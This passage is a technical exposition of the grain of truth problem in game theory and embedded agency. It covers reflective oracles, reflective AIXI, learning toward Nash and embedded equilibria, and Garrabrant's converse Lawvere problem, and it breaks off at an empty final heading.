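The contrarian builders can make any definite map wrong, but the mapmaker could publish a probability instead. Suppose the map gives a probability $p$ that the road will go right, and the builders go left if $p$ is above one half and right if it is below. Every forecast except $p = 1/2$ is then wrong. That forecast is also wrong if the builders always go left when they see it, but it is exactly right if they toss a fair coin. So publishing a probability helps the mapmaker only if the builders respond to it randomly.

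Someone who only wants to make a prediction false has no reason to randomise, but players in a game often do, because an opponent who can predict their moves can exploit them. Well before the literature on embedded agency, game theorists asked whether players who predict one another can all assign positive probability to one another's true strategies.

### Learning to predict other players

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved the classic positive result in 1993. In their setting, players play the same game repeatedly. Each player knows its own payoffs but need not know the others'. It sees every action the others take but starts out unsure of their strategies. A strategy is a rule that gives the probabilities of a player's next action after any history of play. Each player updates its beliefs by Bayes's rule and takes the actions with the highest expected reward, giving less weight to later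 rewards.

If every player's prior has a grain of truth, play almost surely approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. More exactly, for any margin $\varepsilon$ there is a time after which play closely resembles an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching. This happens because the grain of truth eventually makes the players' forecasts nearly correct, and a best response to such forecasts is nearly a best response to the actual strategies.

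This is difficult because the players' strategies are best responses to their beliefs, so the beliefs have to cover those responses. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues describe the grain of truth problem as finding a reasonably large class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

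Kalai and Lehrer gave a small example using the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The class contains every strategy that cooperates until a set round or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. It includes the strategy that never defects first. A player who is sure that the opponent uses one of these strategies only has to decide when to defect first, because after that both will always defect. The best response is therefore in the class, whatever the player's prior over these strategies.

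Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that the class no longer contains all the best responses if it also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. A player who has just defected against an opponent who is probably playing tit-for-tat may do best to cooperate again, but no strategy in the original class returns to cooperation after defecting.

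Adding the missing response to the class may not help. As Meulemans and colleagues explain, the other player then has a new strategy to consider, and that player's best response may now fall outside the first player's class. Adding this response can change the first player's best response, and so on. The class has to contain, from the start, the best responses to beliefs about its own members.

The class of all strategies meets this condition. Countability matters here because that class is uncountable, and Wyeth and colleagues note that it is usually impossible to define a useful prior over it.

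### What the impossibility results assume

Several later results suggested that no rich class could work. Two of them are easiest to explain with matching pennies, a game in which two players each show heads or tails. The first wins 1 if the coins match, the second wins 1 if they differ, and the loser gets nothing. A player who commits to one side can't guarantee any reward, but one who knows the opponent's probabilities can always expect at least 1/2.

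John Nachbar's result of 1997, which he extended in 2005, covers repeated games with a gap of this kind in which no action is always at least as good as the others. According to Wyeth and colleagues, it proves that no class of strategies can meet four conditions at once:

- Learnability: each player learns to predict the others.
- Caution and symmetry: simple changes to a strategy, such as swapping heads and tails, never lead outside the class.
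- Purity: for every randomising strategy in the class, there is also a deterministic one whose every action has more than some fixed positive probability under the first.
- Consistency: each player always has a nearly best response in the class.

In matching pennies, the conditions conflict roughly as follows. Suppose the first player uses a nearly best response from the class. By purity, the class also contains a deterministic version of it. By caution and symmetry, the second player can use a strategy that works out what this version will show and shows the opposite, so the first player always loses. But by learnability, the first player comes to predict this opponent, and a player who can predict a deterministic opponent should always win. This is the diagonal argument with the second player as the contrarian.

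In 2001, Dean Foster and Peyton Young added a small random amount, drawn from a continuous distribution, to each payoff in matching pennies. A player who maximises expected reward will randomise only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected reward. If matching on heads pays 1.01 instead of 1, the first player is indifferent only if the opponent shows heads with probability $1/2.01$, or about 49.75%. For given beliefs, random perturbations produce exact indifference with probability zero, so the players almost surely don't randomise. But one player loses each round, and that player would have chosen the other side if it had predicted its opponent's move. Foster and Young conclude that for almost all perturbations, the players don't learn to predict each other and don't reach a Nash equilibrium.

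Nachbar's result doesn't apply if some strategy in the class randomises in a way that no deterministic member can follow. Foster and Young's argument fails if beliefs can adjust to the payoffs so that the players are exactly indifferent. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduced a device that makes both possible.

### The oracle's questions and answers

A reflective oracle $O$ serves machines that can toss coins and consult $O$ itself. A query is a pair $(M, p)$, where $M$ is a machine that is certain to halt with output 0 or 1, and $p$ is a fraction from 0 to 1. It asks whether $M$ outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$ when it runs with the same oracle. The oracle has to satisfy two conditions:

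$$P(M^O = 1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,p) = 1 \text{ with certainty}$$

$$P(M^O = 1) < p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M,p) = 0 \text{ with certainty}$$

If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may return 1 with any probability. Each answer is independent, even when a machine repeats a query.

For example, if a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3, the oracle has to answer 1 for $p = 0.29$ and 0 for $p = 0.31$. At $p = 0.3$ it can answer either way. Another machine can find the probability to any accuracy by repeatedly halving the range of possible values, but it can't establish that the value is exactly 0.3.

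Let $M$ be a machine that queries the oracle on whether $M$ outputs 1 with probability above one half, then outputs the opposite of the answer. $M$ can refer to itself because a program can contain its own text. If the oracle returns 1 to the query $(M, 1/2)$ with probability $x$, then $M$ outputs 1 with probability $1-x$.

If $1-x$ were above one half, the oracle would have to return 1 with certainty. Then $x$ would be 1, and $M$ would never output 1, which is a contradiction. If $1-x$ were below one half, the oracle would have to return 0 with certainty, and $M$ would always output 1, which is also a contradiction. The only remaining possibility is

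$$1 - x = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

so the oracle has to answer 1 half the time, which the rules allow because the probability is exactly at the threshold. With a threshold of 0.9 instead, the same reasoning shows that $M$ outputs 1 with probability 0.9, and the oracle returns 1 only one time in ten.

$M$ outputs 0 when the oracle returns 1, and 1 when the oracle returns 0. The answers are still correct by the oracle's rules, because they concern $M$'s probability of outputting 1, not its output on a particular run. An agent that assigns probability one half to $M$ outputting 1 is therefore right, although nobody can use the oracle to get a definite and reliable forecast of $M$'s next output.

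The builders who always go left at $p = 1/2$ correspond to a machine that outputs 0 if its probability of outputting 1 is at least one half, and 1 otherwise. No probability is consistent with this rule. But no machine with a reflective oracle can follow it, because the oracle would have to answer reliably when the probability is exactly one half.

The definition also extends to machines that may run for ever. The oracle must then return 1 if $M$ outputs 1 with probability above $p$, and 0 if $M$ outputs 0 with probability above $1-p$. If a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never stops, the oracle must return 1 for thresholds below 0.3 and 0 for thresholds above 0.5, with some freedom in between. Wyeth and colleagues use a slightly stricter version, in which the oracle has a single crossover point in this range and randomises only there.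 This oracle in effect assigns the missing probability of 0.2 to the two outputs, so every machine yields a complete forecast.

### Why such an oracle exists

No reflective oracle can be deterministic, because the self-opposing machine requires a random answer. A graph shows why randomising is enough for that machine. The machine's probability of outputting 1 falls steadily from 1 to 0 as $x$ rises from 0 to 1. The required answer jumps from 0 to 1 when this probability passes one half. Without random answers, the machine's line would pass through the gap at this jump. Random answers fill the gap, so the two lines must cross.

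Fallenstein and colleagues prove the general case with an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. The theorem applies to a rule that assigns a set of permitted points to each point of a suitable space. If the rule satisfies a continuity condition and each permitted set is nonempty and convex, meaning it contains everything between any two of its members, then some point is in its own permitted set. The set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 is convex, unlike the set containing only the answers 0 and 1.

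In the proof, a point is a list of all the oracle's answer probabilities and all the machines' output probabilities. The rule checks one step of each machine at a time. If a machine's next step is a coin toss that comes up heads with probability 1/4, its probability of outputting 1 must be 1/4 of its probability after heads plus 3/4 of its probability after tails. Oracle queries work the same way, with the oracle's answer probabilities in place of the coin's. A list that passes every check describes a reflective oracle.

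For a finite set of queries, the existence of Nash equilibria in ordinary games is enough. If there are $n$ queries, and each query's machine makes at most $B$ oracle calls, all to queries in the set, Fallenstein and colleagues turn them into a game with $n(2B+1)$ players. The self-opposing machine becomes a three-player game. The first player's probability of choosing 1 is the oracle's answer probability. The second player represents the machine's oracle call and plays a variant of matching pennies with the third, which forces the first two players to choose 1 with equal probability.

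These proofs don't show how to compute a complete oracle. Leike and colleagues give a program that does so in the limit. It lists all the queries and, at stage $k$, looks for answers to the first $k$ of them, rounded to multiples of $2^{-k}$. It runs each machine for $k$ steps to check whether the answers break the rules. If the answers can't be refined any further, the program backtracks. There are finitely many options at each stage, so the search eventually settles on a sequence of refinements that converges to a reflective oracle. That oracle is therefore limit-computable, although one never knows how close the current answers are to their limits.

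A reflective oracle therefore can't serve as a halting oracle. If it could, a machine could use it to compute the limit-computable oracle's answer about that same machine accurately enough to do the opposite with certainty, which would be a contradiction.

### Agents that treat one another as part of the world

An agent can choose between two actions with a single query. In Fallenstein and colleagues' construction, the agent's world is a program that can contain other agents. Let $u_0$ and $u_1$ be the utilities, on a scale from 0 to 1, that result from actions 0 and 1. The agent describes a machine $E$ that outputs 1 with probability

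$$\frac{u_1 - u_0 + 1}{2}$$

on average, and takes action 1 if the oracle's answer to $(E, 1/2)$ is 1. The probability is above one half exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility. If action 0 earns \$20, with utility 1, and action 1 earns \$15, with utility 0.75, then $E$ outputs 1 with probability 0.375. The oracle answers 0, and the agent takes the \$20.

Two such agents can avoid an endless loop of simulating each other because each queries the oracle once and acts on the answer. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that when several such agents interact, their choices form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle is reflective on their queries. In matching pennies, each agent shows heads half the time, using randomness from the oracle. The world program needs no separate list of players, because an opponent is a computation like everything else in it. MIRI calls this "a very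 general solution" to the grain of truth problem.

Leike and colleagues used a reflective oracle to build a version of AIXI that belongs to its own hypothesis class. The class contains one environment for every probabilistic machine that can consult the oracle. The oracle fills in the missing probabilities of machines that may not halt. The class is countable and includes every computable environment, and the agent's prior gives every member positive weight.

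The proof has two steps. First, the weighted mixture of all the environments in the class is also in the class, because a machine with the oracle can generate it. Second, for every environment in the class, some machine with the same oracle follows an optimal strategy. That machine compares actions as in the \$20 example. Exact ties make ordinary AIXI harder to compute, but this machine doesn't need to recognise them, because the oracle picks one of the tied actions and both are optimal.

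These steps prove that a machine with the oracle can carry out the Bayes-optimal strategy for the mixture. The agent's hypothesis class therefore includes computable games that contain the agent itself and other equally powerful agents. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Jan Leike's thesis, contains the same result. The agent can be Bayesian without being more powerful than its environment, and its class is countable.

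The adversary kept AIXI out of its own class by rewarding it for acting differently from a copy of itself, but this works only against agents that don't randomise. An agent that randomises can act differently from its copy while both follow the same strategy, so a mismatch doesn't show that the agent has deviated. Every environment in the class has an optimal deterministic strategy, but Leike and colleagues note that machines with the oracle typically can't carry it out.

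Wyeth and colleagues explain that Nachbar's theorem doesn't rule out the corresponding class of strategies because the class satisfies the other three conditions but not purity, which Nachbar's diagonal argument needs. Their explanation also uses a diagonal argument. With all the machines numbered, one strategy in the class queries in round $t$ whether machine $t$ is more likely to show heads, and then shows the other side. If machine $t$ is deterministic, the strategy is certain to differ from it in round $t$. Every deterministic member of the class is on the list, so none can match this strategy with positive probability in every round, as purity requires.

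The paper gives two replies to Foster and Young. The first is that its theory covers only a countable class, so it can't include payoffs perturbed by arbitrary real numbers. This excludes almost all of the perturbations instead of explaining how agents could cope with them. The second reply is better because it addresses the assumption on which Foster and Young's argument depends, that players' beliefs are independent of their payoffs. The oracle's choices about machines that don't halt affect the players' forecasts, and so can make the expected rewards of heads and tails exactly equal, in which case beliefs and payoffs are not independent.

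### From accurate beliefs to good play

A grain of truth lets agents learn to predict what they will see if they keep to their strategies. Whether they also learn to play well depends on what they know at the start and how they choose:

| What the players know | How they choose | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The game and one another's strategies | Best response | A Nash equilibrium, including after histories that never occur |
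| A repeated game with computable payoffs | Best response to beliefs about strategies | Play approaches an approximate Nash equilibrium |
| Neither the game nor the strategies | Best response to beliefs about environments | Play may stay far from any equilibrium |
| Neither the game nor the strategies | Thompson sampling | Each player's strategy becomes nearly a best response, with probability approaching 1 |

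For the repeated game, Wyeth and colleagues completed a claim that the 2016 paper had made without constructing the strategy class or proving that it met Kalai and Lehrer's conditions. They define a strategy $\zeta$ that belongs to the class and covers all of it. For each strategy $\pi$ in the class there is a constant $c > 0$ such that

$$\zeta(\text{actions}) \ge c\,\pi(\text{actions})$$

for every finite sequence of actions, given what the player has observed. The program for $\zeta$ uses its own text to query the oracle about itself, but never simulates itself. If all players use $\zeta$ as their forecast of each opponent and respond optimally, Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies. The 2016 paper had also said that the players must know the others to be Bayesian, which turns out to be unnecessary.

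Play can approach an equilibrium in which everyone randomises, even though each player has a deterministic best response. In matching pennies, for example, players who care very little about future rounds each end up showing heads about half the time. This is possible because the deterministic best responses may lie outside the hypothesis class.

Players who don't know the game can get stuck in poor strategies. Leike and colleagues give an example in which two Bayesian agents play matching pennies without knowing the rules or that there is another player. The first repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always shows heads, so they win two thirds and one third of the rounds respectively. The first could win every round by always showing heads, and the second by repeating tails, tails, heads. But each agent's prior gives a very high probability that any departure from its routine will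 end all reward forever. Neither experiments, so neither finds out that this is false, even though both priors contain a grain of truth.

Thompson sampling avoids this problem by making the agents explore. Each agent draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best strategy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. Leike and colleagues prove that, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, the probability that each such agent is within $\varepsilon$ of a best response approaches 1 in any game that a machine with the oracle can generate. With a suitable oracle, the strategies are limit-computable.

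Wyeth and colleagues also require that the prior's weights sum to 1 and that a machine with the oracle can compute them to any accuracy. The players don't need to know at the start that anyone else exists. The guarantee doesn't cover histories that never occur, because the players can't learn about situations they never meet.

### Agents that predict their own actions

These agents consider environments that contain others like them, but they still plan their own actions rather than predict them. In 2023, Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, an agent that is uncertain about its own strategy. It uses one mixture to predict the environment and another to predict its own future actions. It then takes the action that looks best, assuming it will later behave as predicted. To show that Self-AIXI's behaviour approaches AIXI's, they assumed that its actual strategy belongs to the class of strategies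 it considers, but they didn't construct such a class.

Wyeth and colleagues use a reflective oracle to construct an agent that is in its own hypothesis class. The agent's self-model covers all strategies that machines with the oracle can carry out, including its own, and its environment model covers all environments that such machines can generate. The construction leaves open one technical condition of the earlier convergence result, which concerns how the agent behaves outside its usual course of play. Nobody has shown that any combination of strategy and environment classes meets this condition.

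Meulemans and colleagues use a single mixture for both predictions. Each hypothesis is a "universe" that specifies the agent's actions as well as its observations, so the agent also updates its beliefs after its own actions. If the true universe has positive prior probability, the agent's forecasts of itself and its surroundings converge to the truth. To compare actions, the agent must also give every finite history and action positive probability, because its forecast after a zero-probability action would be undefined.

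Because one mixture covers everything, an agent's own action can be evidence about another agent. Take a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above. Suppose the agent gives equal probability to two universes. In the first, the other player is a twin that always makes the same choice. In the second, the choices are independent. In both universes, each player cooperates half the time. If the agent cooperates, the other player does so with probability 75%, and if it defects, with probability 25%. The expected rewards are

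$$\text{cooperate: } 0.75 \times 3 = 2.25 \qquad \text{defect: } 0.25 \times 5 + 0.75 \times 1 = 2$$

so the agent cooperates. An agent that treated the other player's choice as independent of its own would expect 1.5 from cooperating and 3 from defecting.

A prior that favours short programs makes such connections more likely. If an agent's program takes 1,000 bits, specifying two copies of it in a universe takes only slightly more than 1,000 bits, while specifying two unrelated programs of that length takes about 2,000. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under such a prior, an agent's beliefs always link its own strategy to its environment to some degree.

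According to Meulemans and colleagues, a grain of truth ensures that such agents approach a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's strategy is nearly a best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions correlate with those of others. Under further conditions the agents approach an embedded equilibrium, in which those beliefs match the real similarities between them. They don't necessarily approach a Nash equilibrium, because they consider what an action indicates as well as what it causes, whereas Fallenstein and colleagues' agents consider only what it causes.

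Meulemans and colleagues extend the reflective-oracle construction to universes. They also prove the existence of an alternative, a predictor called the Reflective Universal Inductor. The programs in its hypothesis class can use it to make their own predictions.

### What the agents have to share

These agents still need unlimited processing power even though they are limit-computable, because there is no limit on how long the program that approximates the oracle may take to give good enough answers. The results therefore leave open how an agent with limited time could have consistent beliefs about agents like itself.

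The players also have to use the same oracle, because the oracle determines which equilibrium they follow. Suppose two drivers meet on a road, and each gets a reward of 1 if both keep to the same side and 0 otherwise. This game has three Nash equilibria: both keep left, both keep right, or each picks a side by a fair coin toss. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that for every Nash equilibrium of such a game there is a reflective oracle that produces it. If one driver uses an oracle for keeping left and the other uses an oracle for keeping right, they collide, even though each was certain that the other would keep to the same side.

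Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption of a shared oracle critical and find it hard to justify for people. They suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of one mind. The assumption is more natural when an agent uses a single oracle for its beliefs about itself and its environment. Wyeth and colleagues don't know how special reflective oracles are among solutions to the grain of truth problem. The choice of oracle also affects what machines can compute, since some reflective oracles are limit-computable and others are not.

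The world can't be much more powerful than the agent either. If the agent's oracle is limit-computable, a world with a halting oracle could estimate the agent's forecast of the next bit to within one percentage point, then output whichever bit its estimate makes less likely. The agent would have given that bit a probability of at most 51%, so its log loss would be at least 0.97 bits at every step, and such a world is therefore outside its hypothesis class.

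But a world that contains the agent can't be much weaker computationally than the agent. Every computable world is among the agent's hypotheses, but nothing inside such a world could carry out the universal agent's strategy, because no ordinary program can. Fallenstein and colleagues assume that a machine with access to the agent's own oracle can compute the laws of physics.

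## Does an uncountable, continuous space of agents help?

Agents that use a reflective oracle are programs, so there are only countably many. Garrabrant (2017), in *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory*, asked whether agents could instead form a continuous space, like the points of a line. In this setting, an agent observes one other agent and then chooses between two actions, possibly at random. Its policy specifies the probability of taking the first action for each agent it might observe.

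Let $X$ be the space of agents and $[0,1]^X$ the space of all continuous functions from $X$ to $[0,1]$. Garrabrant asked whether there is a topological space $X$ (a set with enough structure to define continuity) and a continuous map $f$ from $X$ onto $[0,1]^X$. If $f_A(B)$ is the probability that agent $A$ takes the first action when it meets $B$, such a map would have three properties:

- Agents that are nearly alike have nearly the same policy.
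- A small change in the agent that $A$ meets changes $A$'s response only slightly.
- Every policy that responds continuously in this way belongs to at least one agent.

A commenter pointed out that continuous agents can't play matching pennies perfectly, because the best reply to an opponent who shows heads with probability $p$ switches abruptly between heads and tails at $p = 1/2$. But continuity also excludes the builders who go right when the forecast is below one half and left otherwise, a rule that no probability could satisfy.

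### Why Cantor's proof doesn't settle the question

If agents could only answer yes or no, Cantor's proof would forbid such a map for a set of agents of any size. With probabilities, some agent $C$ can have the policy of doing the opposite of what each agent does when it meets itself, as long as

$$f_C(C) = 1 - f_C(C)$$

which holds if $C$ takes each action half the time when it meets itself. The same is true of any other continuous rule $\alpha$ for changing probabilities. The difference $\alpha(p) - p$ is at least 0 when $p = 0$ and at most 0 when $p = 1$, so it must be exactly 0 somewhere in between. Lawvere's theorem therefore produces no contradiction.

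The diagonal argument would rule out such a space if agents chose a compass direction instead of a number in $[0,1]$, because turning every direction by 10 degrees is continuous and has no fixed point. Garrabrant uses this to test proposed solutions, since a construction that would work equally well with a circle in place of $[0,1]$ must contain a mistake.

The real line has as many members as the set of continuous functions from it to $[0,1]$, so size is no obstacle either. A continuous function is determined by its values at the fractions. There are countably many fractions, and countably many real numbers can be combined into a single real number by interleaving their digits. The set of all functions from the real line to $[0,1]$ is larger, but most of those functions aren't continuous.

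The absence of these two obstacles doesn't prove that a suitable space exists. Trimble's *Cantor's theorem for posets* illustrates this with ordered sets. Suppose the answers are 0 and 1, agents have an order, and a policy may never give a higher agent a lower answer. Swapping 0 and 1 is then not permitted, because it reverses their order, and each of the three permitted functions from the answers to themselves has a fixed point. Trimble still proves that no order-preserving map from the agents covers all the permitted policies.

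Garrabrant originally asked for a stronger condition, that agents and policies match one-to-one and continuously in both directions. Sam Eisenstat proved that this is impossible, because Lawvere's proof would then give a fixed point of $\alpha$ that varies continuously with $\alpha$, and no such choice of fixed points exists. For example, let $\alpha(p)$ be 0.3 for $p$ below 0.3, $p$ itself from 0.3 to 0.7, and 0.7 above that. Adding 0.01 to every value makes 0.71 the only fixed point, while subtracting 0.01 makes it 0.29. A tiny change in how the world responds to a forecast can therefore greatly change the only accurate forecast.

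### Why familiar spaces fail

Suppose the agents are the points of the interval $[0,1]$. This space is compact, so every sequence of agents has a subsequence that converges to an agent. If every continuous policy belonged to an agent, then for each $n$ some agent $a_n$ would respond to agent $x$ with probability $x^n$. Some subsequence of these agents would converge to an agent $a$. Because $f$ is continuous, the policies in that subsequence would converge uniformly to the policy of $a$, meaning that the largest difference between their response probabilities and those of $a$ would shrink to zero.

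But the policies $x^n$ have no uniformly convergent subsequence. As $n$ grows, $x^n$ approaches 0 for every $x$ below 1 and remains 1 at $x = 1$. Any limit would therefore jump at $x = 1$, but a uniform limit of continuous functions must be continuous. For example, at $x \approx 0.933$, $x^{10}$ is about one half and $x^{100}$ is only about 0.001. So some continuous policy belongs to no agent.

The real line isn't compact, so it needs a different argument. The mathematician Andrej Bauer asked about this case in *On a proof of Cantor's theorem* (2007), a post on his blog, Mathematics and Computation. He was hoping to find a new proof of Brouwer's theorem that every continuous function from a ball to itself has a fixed point. A reader replied that the map he was asking about doesn't exist, and Bauer agreed.

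One proof uses the fact that any bounded stretch of the line contains only agents of limited precision. For each $n$, there is a distance $d_n$ so small that when agents from $-n$ to $n$ meet an agent from 0 to 1, moving the agent they meet by at most $d_n$ changes each of their responses by less than $1/n$. The proof then defines a policy that is 0 except for a narrow spike at each of the points 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The spike at $1/n$ has height $1/n$ and rises from 0 to its peak within a distance of $d_n$. The policy is continuous, even at 0, because the spikes shrink as they approach it. No agent from $-n$ to $n$ can have this policy, because its response would have to change by $1/n$ within $d_n$. Every agent on the line is in one of these stretches, so no agent has the policy.

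This is another diagonal argument, but the new policy differs from each agent's in how sharply it responds. A contributor to the AI Alignment Forum, who had first hoped that the real line without the whole numbers would work, proved much more generally that no manifold has the required map, and neither does any union of countably many manifolds. (A manifold is a space, such as a line, a sphere or the surface of a doughnut, that looks like ordinary flat space close to each point.) Each of these spaces splits into countably many compact pieces. The policies of the agents in each piece form such a thin set that countably many of these sets can't fill the space of policies.

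In the discussion under *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory*, David Simmons showed that if uniform continuity is required, no metric space of agents can cover all the uniformly continuous policies. A metric space has a distance between any two points, and uniform continuity means that for any desired precision in the responses, a single level of precision in the inputs is enough everywhere. One participant suggested that this version matters because an agent's policy must be uniformly continuous if the agent has to compute its response to a given precision with resources that don't depend on whom it meets. Simmons's method also excludes maps that are merely continuous if the space is a locally compact Polish space, such as any finite-dimensional Euclidean space.

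Simmons then considered policies limited to a fixed level of precision. If each agent is an infinite string of bits, and a policy answers yes or no after reading the first $n$ bits of the other agent, there are $2^{2^n}$ possible policies. A universal rule that finds an agent's policy from the agent's own bits therefore has to read at least $2^n$ bits to tell them all apart. That is 1,024 bits for policies that read 10 bits, and more than a billion for policies that read 30. Such a rule exists, but Simmons considered it infeasible to implement.

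### FairBot and the ubiquitous version

Garrabrant (2017), in *The Ubiquitous Converse Lawvere Problem*, asks whether some space $X$ has a continuous map to $[0,1]^X$ with a stronger property, ubiquity. A continuous map $f$ from $X$ to $Y$ is ubiquitous if, for every continuous map $g$ from $X$ to $Y$, $f(x) = g(x)$ for at least one $x$. A ubiquitous map to $[0,1]^X$ would also cover every policy, because $g$ could send all agents to any single policy.

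The motivation is a prisoner's dilemma in which each player can see the other's program. Let $f_A(B)$ now be the probability that $A$ cooperates with $B$, and let $A$'s reward be

$$2f_B(A) - f_A(B)$$

Mutual cooperation earns each player 1 and mutual defection earns 0, while a lone defector gets 2 and the other player gets $-1$. Garrabrant wanted a player called FairBot that cooperates with every opponent with the same probability that the opponent cooperates with it. If both cooperate with probability $p$, the opponent's expected reward is $2p - p = p$, so it does best by cooperating with certainty.

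A map that covers every policy isn't obviously enough to produce FairBot. It guarantees that for any agent $A$, some agent $A'$ treats each opponent as that opponent treats $A$, but $A'$ may not be $A$. A ubiquitous map solves this. Let $g$ assign to each agent $A$ the policy of treating others as they treat $A$. Ubiquity guarantees that some agent's policy is the one $g$ assigns to it, and that agent is FairBot.

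The same reasoning produces UnfairBot, which cooperates with probability $1-p$ if its opponent cooperates with probability $p$. When FairBot plays UnfairBot, each cooperates half the time. If answers had to be definite rather than probabilistic, the match would be a paradox, because FairBot has to copy UnfairBot's move and UnfairBot has to reverse FairBot's.

### McCallum's preprint

Rupert McCallum initially announced a positive answer to Garrabrant's original question and submitted it to a journal, but Alex Mennen pointed out a problem. In a 2020 preprint, McCallum claims the opposite, that standard set theory proves no such space exists. He also offers a weaker positive result.

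The negative proof relies on Lawvere's argument being constructive, meaning that it shows how to find a fixed point given the map from agents to policies. McCallum considers a collection of real numbers that contains everything computable from its members, and claims that some continuous function from $[0,1]$ to itself belongs to the world restricted to these numbers but has no fixed point among them.

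That step appears to be mistaken. Functions of this kind exist on a square, but on an interval one can find a fixed point by repeated halving. If some fraction is a fixed point, the collection contains it. If none is, $\alpha(p) - p$ is nonzero at every fraction, so a program can determine its sign at each midpoint and keep the half of the interval where the sign changes. These halves shrink to a fixed point, which the collection contains because a program can compute it. McCallum's conclusion may still be true, but the proof as written doesn't establish it.

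The positive result uses two notions of closeness for the same agents. Each agent is a string of uncountably many bits, with length $\omega_1$, the first uncountable ordinal. An agent's own policy may depend on infinitely many of its bits, but other agents' responses to it can depend, to any given accuracy, on only finitely many of them.

It is easy to cover every policy under these rules, because there are as many policies as ordinary infinite strings of bits, so the first infinite stretch of an agent's string can name its policy. It is harder to make Lawvere's proof work as well. For this, McCallum requires that any number in $[0,1]$ that varies continuously with an agent's policy and with its bits as others see them also varies continuously with those bits alone.

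This requirement seems impossible to meet. One such number is the largest difference between an agent's policy and some fixed policy. If this number varies continuously with the bits as others see them, whichever fixed policy we choose, then so does the agent's policy itself. But the space of agents is compact in the observers' sense of closeness, so the argument that excluded $[0,1]$ applies again, with policies that report one bit of the other agent in place of the functions $x^n$.

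McCallum acknowledges that such a large space of agents may have no practical use. In *Scott Garrabrant's problem on recovering Brouwer as a corollary of Lawvere* (2020), McCallum suggested a smaller version for policies computable in polynomial time, although the agents could not all be that simple. Mennen replied that the bit-strings would have to be much longer than McCallum had supposed, and McCallum agreed that this made the smaller version less interesting.

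### Scott's domains

In 1969, Dana Scott found spaces that contain their own function spaces. These spaces are called domains, and their points represent states of partial information. A function between domains is continuous if adding input never removes output and each piece of output depends on only a finite part of the input.

*A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (Higuchi, 2025) discusses one example, the collection of all sets of whole numbers. Consider instructions such as "if the input contains 2 and 5, put 7 in the output". Each such instruction is a finite text, so we can number them all. Each set of whole numbers then picks out a list of instructions, and every continuous function from this collection to itself can be written as such a list. There are uncountably many sets of whole numbers, and each one is both a possible input and a function.

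Applied to forecasts, this approach replaces definite probabilities with intervals. Suppose an agent starts with the forecast $[0,1]$, which conveys no information, and narrows the interval as it learns more. The rule $p \to 1-p$ sends $[0.2, 0.4]$ to $[0.6, 0.8]$. It leaves the exact forecast of one half unchanged, but it also leaves $[0.3, 0.7]$ and $[0,1]$ unchanged. An agent that starts at $[0,1]$ and applies the rule repeatedly therefore stays at $[0,1]$.

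Participants in the discussion of Garrabrant's question noted that a domain of this kind would answer it if one could continuously collapse the domain onto an ordinary copy of $[0,1]$ inside it. No such collapse exists, because every continuous function from one of Scott's domains to ordinary numbers is constant. The function has to assign a number even to the state of no information, and it can't change that number when more information arrives.

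### Replacing continuity with computability

In *Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem*, Eisenstat (2017) gives up continuity instead. The agents are numbered programs that can consult a reflective oracle. A policy assigns a probability to each program's number, and is permitted if some program with the oracle always halts and outputs 1 with exactly those probabilities. Eisenstat proves that a single machine with the oracle can carry out every permitted policy, given the number of the agent whose policy it should follow.

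Programs that never halt make this impossible without an oracle. Eisenstat's machine replaces each program with one that always produces an output, by repeatedly halving a range of probabilities. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. The machine queries the oracle on whether the probability of a 1 is above 0.5, and the oracle returns 0. The machine then tosses a fair coin. On heads it outputs 0, and on tails it queries the oracle about 0.25, the midpoint of the remaining range. The oracle returns 1, so the machine tosses again, outputting 1 on heads and continuing with the range from 0.25 to 0.5 on tails.

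The machine stops after two questions on average and outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.3. If the original program sometimes fails to halt, the machine still always outputs an answer, and it gives each answer at least as often as the program did. Eisenstat also uses Kleene's recursion theorem to prove the ubiquitous version, so a true FairBot exists among these agents.

A commenter asked why this needed a new name, since it resembled the familiar fact that a universal Turing machine can run every program. Eisenstat agreed that the property was of this kind. He had written in the post that the topological questions remained open, but that the computable version was equally satisfying for studying agents that reason about one another. The construction can't independently prove Brouwer's theorem, because the existence of reflective oracles depends on Kakutani's theorem, which generalises Brouwer's.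 It also doesn't use an uncountable space, since the agents are the whole numbers.

Even the whole numbers can satisfy a literal version of Garrabrant's condition if one changes the rules of logic. *The Countable Reals* (Bauer and Hanson, 2024) constructs a mathematical universe in which the whole numbers map onto the set of all functions from the whole numbers to $[0,1]$. In that universe, Brouwer's theorem follows directly from Lawvere's.

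Bauer and Hanson start from a sequence of real numbers discovered by Joseph Miller. If a program computes a number between 0 and 1 from approximations to the sequence, and the result is the same whichever approximations it receives, then that number is already in the sequence. Cantor's method for finding a number outside a sequence doesn't meet this condition, because the number it finds can depend on the approximations. Their result requires giving up the law of excluded middle, which holds that every statement is either true or false, and the axiom of countable choice, which allows infinitely many choices without a rule for making them.

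## What does limited computation add?

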